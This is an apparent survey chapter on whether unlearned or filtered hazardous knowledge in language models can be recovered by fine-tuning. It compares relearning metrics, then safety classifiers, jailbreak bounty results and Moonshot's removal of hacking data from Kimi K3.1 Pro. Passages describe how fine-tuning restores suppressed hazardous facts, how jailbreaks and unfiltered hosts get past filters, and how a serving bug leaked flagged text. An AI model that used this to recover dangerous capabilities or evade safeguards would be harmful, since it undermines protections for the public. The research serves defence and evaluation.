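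The benefit seems to be limited to precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another group's models, whose training data had been filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found no consistent gain in resistance. They suggest that specific scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without having learned anything precise. Their own models were fairly weak for their size and had not been trained as chatbots, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

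The public claims were stronger than the paper's findings. In a University of Oxford (2025) press release, Casper said that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiments showed that the model learned slowly within a set amount of training, which doesn't mean that it couldn't learn.

### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

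Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the absence of information cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery.

A simple model has one weight, a, and outputs ax, where the input x is 1 or −1 and the correct answer is x. When a = 0, the output is always zero, so it holds no information about the answer. Half the average squared error is (a − 1)²/2, which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, which makes the model perfect. So no general rule can guarantee that models whose output holds no information about the answer need more than one training step to learn it.

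Models with identical outputs can also learn differently. Suppose a model outputs abx, where a and b are weights and x is the input. The weights (0, 1) and (0, 0) both give zero for every input. One training step from (0, 1) leads to (1, 1), which is a perfect model. Ordinary training never leaves (0, 0), because changing either weight alone has no effect on the output. The general theorem follows the same reasoning. Many rearrangements of a large model's weights change how fast it learns without changing its outputs or the information it contains, so a guarantee based on information alone can be no stronger than what holds for the fastest-learning arrangement.

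Deeb and Roger's definition is still useful despite the theorem. If a model's weights hold no information about an arbitrary date, an attacker can't extract that date by training the model on other, unrelated dates. Rosati and colleagues consider a different attacker, who already has suitable training data and wants the model to learn from it quickly. Removing the information doesn't guarantee that this learning will be slow.

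Conversely, the behaviour can fade while all the information remains. Suppose a training example pushes a weight to 0.1 or −0.1, depending on its label, and each later example shrinks the weight by 10%. After 20 more examples, the weight is about 0.012 or −0.012. The label now barely affects the output, but the sign of the weight still identifies it exactly. In experiments with the language model Pythia-160M, recovery likewise tended to take longer when the material had appeared earlier in training.

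### The Deep Ignorance models again

Rosati and colleagues then repeated the comparison of the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models. They rearranged each model's weights, changing its outputs only by rounding error, and trained every version for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions. The table gives the median number of steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, and the average final accuracy over three runs.

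| Model | Steps to 60% | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rearranged to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rearranged to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rearranged filtered model learned the training questions as quickly as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model had seen all the hazardous text, yet it looked more resistant to relearning than the filtered model as released. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

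The results don't fully support the stronger conclusion in the paper's introduction, which calls the original resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were arranged. On new questions, which test knowledge better because any model can memorise the ones it trains on, the fast filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one. With three runs and a standard deviation of about five points, that gap could be real or due to chance. The comparison also gives the filtered model a faster arrangement of weights but leaves the unfiltered one as released, although an attacker could presumably speed up both.

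The training budgets also differ, so a run of 293 steps on test questions doesn't replicate one of 10,000 steps on scientific papers. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, and say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful.

A smaller experiment raises a problem for relearning tests in general. Rosati and colleagues unlearned a task from BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and found that it needed 252 steps on average to recover, while a control that had never trained on the task needed only 75. By this comparison, the edit had removed the ability. In a single further run, they rearranged the weights without changing the model's outputs or the information it contained, and recovery time fell from 280 steps to 25. This is faster than the control, so the same comparison would now suggest that the ability had only been suppressed. A sounder test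 would look for the weight arrangement that lets each model learn the task fastest, and then compare the edited model with the control.

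## Experiments on whether the size of an edit predicts recovery

A relearning test takes time, and its result can depend on how a model's weights are arranged. Researchers have therefore looked for a property of the edit that predicts whether forgotten material will return. One group proposes the distance between the original and edited weights, another how much the edit disrupts the model's other abilities, and a third which weights the edit changes. These properties often occur together, but an edit can change the weights a lot but barely affect retained behaviour, or do the opposite.

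### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set. Their main model was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and then made it unlearn 500 of them.

The researchers concentrated on atypical photographs, which a model usually labels correctly only if it has memorised them. Most aeroplanes look alike, so a model that never saw a typical one still labels it correctly, and unlearning it makes no difference. The retrained reference labelled just under half of the atypical aeroplanes correctly.

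Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forget set to about 50%, but it rose to nearly 100% when Siddiqui and colleagues trained the edited models further on the retain set alone. The reference model stayed at about 50% after the same training, so the retained photographs didn't teach the models the missing labels, and the edits had only suppressed them. Accuracy recovered less when the researchers used new photographs instead of the retain set, so images from the original training seem to be better at restoring the suppressed labels.

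The researchers then measured how far each method had moved the weights, using the square root of the sum of squared changes. Random relabelling, circuit breaking and SCRUB (which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones) had moved them only a little, and these models recovered almost completely. Methods that shrink the weights during further training on the retain set had moved them farther, and their models recovered less.

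Two new methods deliberately increase the distance from the original weights. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains the model on the retain set to repair the damage. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set with an extra term that rewards this distance. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. TAR, a method meant to protect language models against tampering, added no resistance in the same tests.

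The most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs. Distance and damage rose together, so this experiment can't show which of them slowed recovery. Weight Dist Reg also needs tuning. It became vulnerable when used with unchanged settings on ResNet-34, a network almost twice as large, although the paper also lists it among the robust methods for that network.

Distance alone can't make a model slow to relearn. Swapping a network's hidden units moves its weights a long way without affecting how it trains, so the swapped model would relearn just as fast. Siddiqui and colleagues found a correlation among particular methods, which move the weights in less arbitrary ways.

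### Linear mode connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues also examined the models that lie between the original and the edited one. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models, the straight path between them is

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t between 0 and 1.

The two models are linearly connected if the loss L at every point satisfies

L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂).

A rise above this line is called a barrier. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) adapts the definition to unlearning by requiring the loss to stay low on the retain set and high on the forget set.

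Suppose a model with weights (a, b) outputs abx for input x, and the correct answer is x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the correct answer. But halfway between them, at (0, 0), the output is always zero, so there is a barrier between two models that behave identically.

On CIFAR-10, Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between the original model and the retrained reference, although both had started from the same initial weights. They also found barriers for the unlearning methods with some resistance to relearning, but none for SCRUB. A third new method, CBFT, is designed to create a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint. It produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little. It also resisted relearning less well than the two methods that increase distance. Distance was therefore the better predictor of resistance, though CBFT resisted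 relearning well on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

Barriers were almost useless for language models in *Distance Is Not Enough*, which tested edited versions of Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU. Of 46 versions, 42 had no barrier between them and the original model, so the measure couldn't rank them. The other four came from one pruning method.

Cheng and Amiri instead examined the path from an unlearned language model to the retrained reference. For most methods, the forgetting scores didn't change smoothly along this path, even when the two models had similar general performance. NPO was the exception. Cheng and Amiri interpret a smooth path as a sign that two models work in similar ways, so most methods appear to reach their scores by a different mechanism from retraining.

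Forgetting was also uneven along the path from the original model to the unlearned one, so moving halfway doesn't produce half the forgetting. Much of the path changed the model's behaviour very little. The model first stopped reproducing the forgotten text word for word, and only later lost more of the underlying knowledge.

Cheng and Amiri also averaged the weights of two models trained with NPO and three models from a curved path between them. After further training on Wikipedia text, the averaged model retained its unlearning much better than an ordinary NPO model. They attribute this to a flatter loss, meaning that small changes to the weights have less effect. If they are right, a model could resist relearning without being unusually far from the original.

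### Disruption of retained behaviour

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, link reversible unlearning to damage to the model's general abilities. In 50 runs, they unlearned cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned each edited model. They marked the point in each run where loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, for example from 2.000 to 2.002. Fine-tuning usually reversed the forgetting that came after this point, but it restored accuracy at most to its level there, so the earlier forgetting remained.

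Sondej and Yang found the threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, and all 50 runs used variants of their own method. The pattern therefore needs a test on other methods with the threshold fixed in advance.

Their explanation is that a simple edit mostly changes components that many facts share. An edit can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by removing the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of naming something after "is". In Llama-3.2-1B, an update against this fact also disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. The model uses the same shared components to predict an attacker's training text, so training on that text repairs them and brings the forgotten fact back.

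A small example reproduces the effect. Suppose a fact to forget has activation (3, 1) and a fact to keep has activation (3, 0), so they share the first entry. The smallest weight change that lowers the output for the fact to forget by 1 is (−0.3, −0.1), which also lowers the output for the fact to keep by 0.9. Training only on the fact to keep then repairs that loss by raising the first weight by 0.3, which also restores 0.9 of the 1 removed from the output for the fact to forget.

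The change (0, −1) also lowers the first output by 1, but it doesn't affect the retained fact. Training on the retained fact then has no error to correct, so the first output doesn't recover. This edit is about three times as long as the smallest one (1 compared with 0.32).

CIR, short for Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, looks for edits of the second kind. For one token, the ordinary update to a weight matrix is proportional to gaᵀ, where a is the activation entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. CIR cleans both vectors before multiplying them. If m is the average activation scaled to length 1, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the directions in which activations vary most, the cleaned activation is

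a′ = a − (a·m)m,

a″ = a′ − Σ (a′·pᵢ)pᵢ.

The same procedure turns g into g″, and the update uses g″a″ᵀ. Sondej and Yang remove 24 common components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They estimate these components from the forget set and recompute them after every pass through the data. AlphaEdit also uses projection, but only on the input side.

The relearning test trained the models for 100 passes on related hazardous facts and tested them on other facts. Sondej and Yang stopped unlearning with CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, neither rival method lowered accuracy by more than about one point, so they allowed the rivals a rise of 3%. After the relearning test, CIR's reduction in accuracy was still 80 times that of the best rival for biology and 30 times for cybersecurity. These ratios are large mainly because the rivals' remaining reductions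 were so small. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the best rival's remaining reduction for biology was at most 1.25 points.

A comparison at equal disruption is more informative. Sondej and Yang edited layers 6 to 12 in three ways, with disruption limited to 0.5% and no training on retained data. After relearning, accuracy on cybersecurity was 57.2% with circuit breaking alone, 43.7% when they added CIR, and 37.4% when they also changed the loss to target the output of each MLP, the part of a layer thought to store most facts. The amount of disruption therefore doesn't determine the outcome. However, these figures don't separate how much each method made the model forget from how much it relearned, and there was no control model that had never learned the facts.

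Raising CIR's own limit from 0.1% to 1% brought little further lasting reduction. Some of the recovery may also come from guessing, since the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. Sondej and Yang warn that CIR suits specific facts better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the components behind a tendency may be common in ordinary text, and CIR would leave those alone.

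### Placement of the edit

According to *Distance Is Not Enough*, an edit lasts if it falls on weights that matter for the forget set and not for the retain set. For a weight W that multiplies input j, the paper defines two kinds of importance:

F = |W| x_f / x_r and R = |W| x_r / x_f,

where x_f and x_r are the typical sizes of input j on the forget set and the retain set. A tiny constant in each denominator avoids division by zero. Let D hold the squared change in every weight. The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap is

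FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, and their inputs have typical sizes (1, 2) on the forget set and (2, 1) on the retain set. Then F = (0.5, 2) and R = (2, 0.5). Changing only the second weight gives a FRAG of 0.73, changing only the first gives −0.73, and changing both equally gives 0. The size of the change doesn't affect these values.

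This score should predict recovery because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. Training on retained text can therefore hardly move a weight whose input is close to zero on that text, so an edit to that weight should survive. The argument is weaker if the attacker can also train on the forgotten text, which activates those inputs again.

The main test used 30 edited versions of Llama-3.2 with 1 or 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each for one pass on the forget and retain sets together and measured how much of the forgotten text returned. The rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would mean a higher score always goes with less recovery. Six of the versions came from the paper's own unlearning method, which aims for a high FRAG. Without them, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

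FRAG separates concentrated edits from spread-out ones much better than it ranks the spread-out ones, so its correlation with recovery partly reflects a difference between two groups of methods. An edit's placement predicts recovery only under some definitions of an important weight. In a test on 15 versions of the smaller model, the correlation was −0.92 with the paper's importance measure but +0.57 with Fisher information.

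The paper's unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), scores each MLP weight by its rank on F, with a penalty for a high rank on R and a preference for large weights. It then sets the top few per cent to zero. The table gives results on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before and after one pass of training on retained data. Selective Pruning is an earlier method that chooses whole neurons, and the last row shows the results of adding random noise to every MLP weight.

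| Edit | Distance | FRAG × 100 | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.3 → 58.1 | 78.8 → 79.2 |
| RMU | 26.3 | 0.2 | 47.9 → 55.2 | 78.2 → 79.1 |
| Selective Pruning | 464.1 | 3.1 | 51.5 → 51.3 | 76.4 → 77.1 |
| FRP | 443.4 | 9.2 | 42.9 → 41.7 | 66.8 → 70.7 |
| Random noise | 403.8 | 0.4 | 56.2 → 53.5 | 74.0 → 75.2 |

FRP kept hazardous accuracy lowest, but it lowered general knowledge on MMLU by 12 points, far more than RMU or Selective Pruning did. The noise moved the weights almost as far as FRP did but removed hardly any hazardous knowledge. The noisy model's hazardous accuracy didn't rise after training either, but it had little forgotten knowledge to recover. FRAG gives the noisy model a low score, while distance alone would rank it close to the pruned models.

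The protection was temporary on TOFU, where the paper measures extraction strength, a score that is higher when a model needs less of an answer as a prompt to complete the rest. The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B for ten passes on the forget and retain sets together. The score then reached 0.75 after FRP, 0.82 after NPO and 0.999 after RMU, but only 0.37 for the retrained reference. Compared with the reference, all three methods had suppressed the material rather than removed it.

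### Relearning convergence delay

The three predictors try to avoid a relearning test. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, still run one but score the whole course of recovery. Their measure adds up the remaining error at each step:

RCD = Σ [Φ(θₜ) − Φ*],

where Φ(θₜ) is the error on the forget set after t steps of relearning and Φ* is the lowest error that training can reach. Suppose two edited models start with an error of 60% and both end at zero. If the first goes through 60%, 20% and 0%, its score is 0.8. If the second goes through 60%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 0%, its score is 1.7. A comparison of only the first and last errors would miss the difference.

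For gradient descent on a convex loss, Tran and Woo prove that

RCD ≤ κ(L₀ − L*),

where L₀ is the edited model's loss on the forget set, L* is the lowest possible loss, and κ is the ratio of the loss's greatest to its smallest curvature. With a suitable step size, each step removes at least 1/κ of the remaining gap. The gap after t steps is therefore at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times the original one, and these terms add up to κ. If κ is 10 and the initial gap is 2, the total is at most 20.

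The bound is an upper limit, so it can't guarantee slow recovery. A model that relearns everything in one step also satisfies it. The proof also assumes that κ never increases during training, and a neural network's loss isn't convex.

Tran and Woo nevertheless use the bound to design an unlearning method. At each step, it shrinks the weights slightly and adds a little noise while training on the retain set. One version also applies gradient ascent to the forget set. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, they unlearned a random 30% of the training images from a ResNet-50 classifier. The version with noise alone labelled 50.8% of the forgotten images correctly, close to the retrained reference's 47.0%, and also had a high relearning delay.

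A high delay can also indicate damage. SALUN, a rival method that edits only the weights most sensitive to the forget set, had a high delay too, but its accuracy on the retained images was 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for the reference. A model this damaged may relearn the forget set slowly because it learns everything slowly.

The prediction also failed for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was edited to stop it producing nude images. Adding noise to ESD, an existing unlearning method, cut the share of nude images from 41.3% to 22.4%, but the delay score fell from 538 to 524, meaning the model was slightly easier to retrain. Adding both noise and gradient ascent also reduced nude images but lowered the delay score further, to 517. Tran and Woo suggest the prediction failed because they trained with the Adam algorithm instead of plain gradient descent. If so, the measure depends on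 how the model is trained as well as on the model itself.

### Separating distance from disruption

The three main studies differ in almost everything that could affect recovery.

| Study | Material to forget | Model | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | 500 photographs | Mainly 11 million weights | Usually 10 passes over the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 forgotten photographs |
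| Sondej and Yang | Hazardous facts | 8 billion weights | 100 passes over related facts |
| *Distance Is Not Enough* | Invented biographies; hazardous facts | 1 to 14 billion weights | Mostly one pass over the retain set, the forget set or both |

Raw distances aren't comparable across these models because they depend on the number of weights as well as the strength of the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on 11 million weights moves them a total distance of about 66. The noise on Qwen had a standard deviation of only 0.004, but it was spread over about a thousand times as many weights and moved them about 404.

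Even within one model, a larger edit can be less resistant to recovery. On TOFU, the retrained reference is a copy of the same pretrained model, fine-tuned without the forget set. For Llama-3.2-1B in the largest forgetting task, the distance from the original was 3.3 for the reference and 111 for the FRP model. After one pass over both sets, extraction strength was 0.07 for the reference and 0.12 for the FRP model, so the reference resisted recovery better.

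Siddiqui and colleagues' results seem to contradict Sondej and Yang's, because the most resistant classifiers in Siddiqui's experiments were also the most damaged. The order of training may explain this. Weight Distortion adds noise and then trains on the retain set for 100 passes, so a later attack with the same photographs can repair little more. The noise destroyed memories of atypical photographs, which a classifier doesn't learn from the rest of the data.

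A large change in weights can cause little disruption, as Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) found in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. Their method, REPO, trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless tokens by their activations, and trains the language model to make the classifier fail. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original model's. REPO changed the weights more than NPO or the related method DPO, which favours preferred answers over rejected ones. Gemma-2B's MMLU accuracy was 42.2% after REPO, against 41.8% for the original model.

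Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues then took versions of GPT-2 Medium edited with REPO, DPO or NPO and fine-tuned them on ten toxic examples. On a separate set of prompts, the average toxicity score rose from 0.206 to 0.294 for REPO, from 0.224 to 0.357 for DPO and from 0.230 to 0.377 for NPO. On prompts like those used for unlearning, all three scores rose by similar amounts, between 0.053 and 0.059, so part of REPO's advantage was that it started lower. Training on harmless text alone brought back very little toxicity with any of the three methods, unlike the near-complete recovery in the image classifiers.

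*Distance Is Not Enough* holds distance roughly constant in one comparison and disruption in another. At nearly equal distances on Llama-3.2-1B (86 and 89), extraction strength rose by 0.173 after Selective Pruning and by 0.079 after FRP. The FRP model had also lost more general ability, so neither distance nor disruption explains why it recovered less. In the second comparison, RMU and FRP models had about the same general ability, but the RMU models recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times as much. This is evidence against disruption as a complete explanation, but it doesn't rule out distance, because FRP moves the weights much farther than RMU.

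FRP also doesn't fit a strict version of Sondej and Yang's rule. On Qwen it did far more damage than their threshold would probably allow, yet training on retained data restored about four points of MMLU accuracy and no cybersecurity knowledge. But this test was much weaker than theirs, because it made only one pass over data that contained no hazardous facts. A longer attack with related facts might have restored more.

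Most of these results are consistent with the idea that the attacker's training reverses an edit to the extent that it pushes the changed weights back. In the example with activations (3, 1) and (3, 0), the edits (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have the same length, but training on the retained fact completely reverses the first and doesn't change the second. Disruption of retained behaviour is a warning sign of this push, and FRAG uses the inputs to estimate where the push will be weak. Moving the weights further makes recovery harder only when the extra movement is in directions that the attacker's data doesn't correct.

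On this account, recovery also depends on the attacker's data, so no property of the edit alone can determine it. Training on the forgotten fact would reverse both edits. A direct test would compare edits with the same distance and retained performance but different placement. It would also include a model that never learned the material and vary the relearning data.

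## Filters and data removal in deployed systems

An attacker can retrain a model only with access to its weights or to a service that fine-tunes it. A company that controls both can leave a dangerous capability in the model and put a safety filter between the model and its users. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed measurements of such a filter. The filter interrupts very few conversations, but when it does, the user loses the rest of the answer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, can't make anyone else run a filter. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it instead removed hacking material from part of the training, but the model still solved most of the tasks in a hacking test.

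### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guard a Claude model with two classifiers. One checks the user's message before the model answers. The other estimates, after every token of the answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if this estimate exceeds a threshold, so in the terms of run-time enforcement, the output classifier is a monitor that can only halt.

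Both classifiers are language models fine-tuned mainly on synthetic examples. The examples cover the categories in a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. A language model writes questions and answers for each category, and the researchers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, they change the list and retrain the classifiers.

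The researchers paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions on a subject. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

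The researchers traced one apparent success reported to them to a programming error in the serving software. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

A later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. These figures are for the later version, not the prototype that withstood the 4,720 hours of testing. When Sharma and colleagues applied the new method to the prototype's broader list of dangers, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of real traffic.

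### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports three further designs. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Live queries refused | Serious failures found | Test queries |
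|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The second design reads each answer together with its question, because testers had obtained harmful answers that looked harmless on their own. The attacks that produced these answers also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

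The third and fourth designs are cascades, in which a check that uses little compute covers everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in photographs, whose fast first test rejected most of the candidates. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check, because an alarm only triggers the second check.

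In the fourth design, the low-compute check is a linear probe on the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier. The probe also averages its score over recent tokens, since a single false alarm would otherwise end a harmless answer.

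The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the answer would continue even though the probe's score is positive. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation required.

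Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the fall is smaller than it first appears. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% was measured during a month of "shadow deployment", in which the filter classified live traffic without acting on it. It includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower still. The rate among chemists and biologists could also be much higher than this average over all traffic. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions.

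The evidence that the final design is the strongest is also weak. If it had failed as often as the third design, the expected number of serious failures in 198,000 queries would have been 1.7, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 48%. Even at the first design's failure rate, that chance would have been about 12%. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third or fourth design, but experts outside the programme found some for the third, using automated tools and considerable effort.

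### Intervening rarely and changing little

A refusal rate measures how often a filter acts but does not measure how much it changes each time. Suppose a service produces 10,000 answers of 400 words each, and a filter blocks five of them before the first word. The filter has changed 0.05% of the answers, but it has removed those five entirely. If each of the five contained one harmful passage of 40 words, deleting only those passages would have changed the same number of answers and removed a tenth as much text.

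Anthropic's classifiers are close to a least-change intervention only in the first sense. Redrawing each unsafe answer until one passes the safety test gives the safe distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. This result assumes the test is perfect, and redrawing can be dangerous when it isn't.

Suppose an attack makes 99% of a model's answers harmful, and the classifier misses 1% of the harmful ones and never flags a safe one. If the system stops the conversation when an answer is flagged, the attacker gets a harmful answer in 0.99% of attempts. If it instead redraws until an answer passes, about half of the answers that get through are harmful, because 1% of draws are safe and 0.99% are harmful answers that the classifier misses. A developer who expects attacks therefore has a good reason to stop the conversation, even though this is a larger change than redrawing.

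Stopping an answer partway is a smaller change than withholding all of it, but the user keeps the text that came before the stop. If the classifier flags a 400-token answer at token 300, the user has already seen 299 tokens. A streaming filter must therefore detect harm before the important details appear, when it has less evidence.

### Blocking, redaction and rewriting

Redaction deletes only the harmful passage. Rewriting replaces the passage, or the whole answer, with a safe version, as with the filter that added a microwave-safe bowl to an assistant's cooking advice. Both can preserve useful text that blocking would discard, but they need more information. For example, a classifier must locate the harmful passage to redact it, whereas it can block an answer just by detecting that it is harmful.

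Each label in the training data for Anthropic's classifiers applies to a whole answer or exchange, so it doesn't mark which part is harmful. Some harmful exchanges also have no single passage to delete. Cunningham and colleagues describe answers whose parts look harmless separately and become harmful only when read together with the question. A second model could rewrite such answers if it understood the exchange, but it might leave in harmful details or introduce errors. Because only 0.05% of queries are flagged, rewriting would add little computation. Anthropic's two papers measure how often the filter refuses, but not how much useful text each refusal withholds.

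Tests of Claude Fable 5, a later and more capable model, give some idea of the loss. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the model's filters block offensive hacking techniques, biology and life sciences, and attempts to extract its summarised thinking. Anthropic calls the filters deliberately conservative and accepts that they sometimes stop harmless technical work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. If all blocked questions counted as wrong and were no harder than the rest, the filters blocked about 40% of the questions on an ordinary science exam. A safeguard that rarely affects average traffic can still severely disrupt work in one field.

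Anthropic passes flagged Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which writes a new answer. This fallback discards all of Fable 5's text but can preserve much of its usefulness. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex tasks, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a success rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed itself, 17.6% for tasks that went to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that about 15% of tasks went to Opus 4.8. Refusing those tasks would have lowered the overall rate to about 19.3%, so the fallback recovered most of what blocking would have lost, though it isn't clear how many of the diverted tasks Fable 5 would have solved.

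In its system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, and that the filters would still block some harmless uses. The filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of the highest severity.

The price of a refusal also depends on how accurate the classifier is. Anthropic says on its help pages that it charges for some requests it blocks before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks. As of September 2026, it does this only for the categories with the lowest false alarm rates, which include biology but not hacking. If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and the tokens already written.

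### Dependence on weights and serving systems

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Fable 5 without its safeguards is as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from general release. The classifiers let Anthropic sell access to a model with this ability, but anyone who stole the weights could run the model without them. Reapplying K-FADE's stored update after fine-tuning likewise works only while the company controls which version of the model is run.

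When the weights are public, each host decides whether to use a filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which had an active filter, with another company's service, which ran the official weights without one. The two setups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect, but it does show that a user could avoid Moonshot's filter by choosing another provider. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that a developer also can't recall weights or update their safeguards after people have downloaded them.

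### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services in October 2026 and later published the weights on the *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks.

According to Maier's summary of Moonshot's announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the data for mid-training (a stage after the main pretraining) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

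Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) gives the scores of four models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
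| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is especially valuable because developers rarely publish a control of this kind. It is good evidence that removing the data lowered the score. Without the removal, the new training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points. The removal prevented 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth. The model failed 19% of tasks with the removal, double the 9.5% it failed without it.

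Allowing three attempts makes the difference look smaller. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, the scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt, and either version would solve more than 99% of the tasks within ten attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this calculation overstates how much repeated attempts help, but it shows why a version with a lower score may only delay a persistent user rather than stop them.

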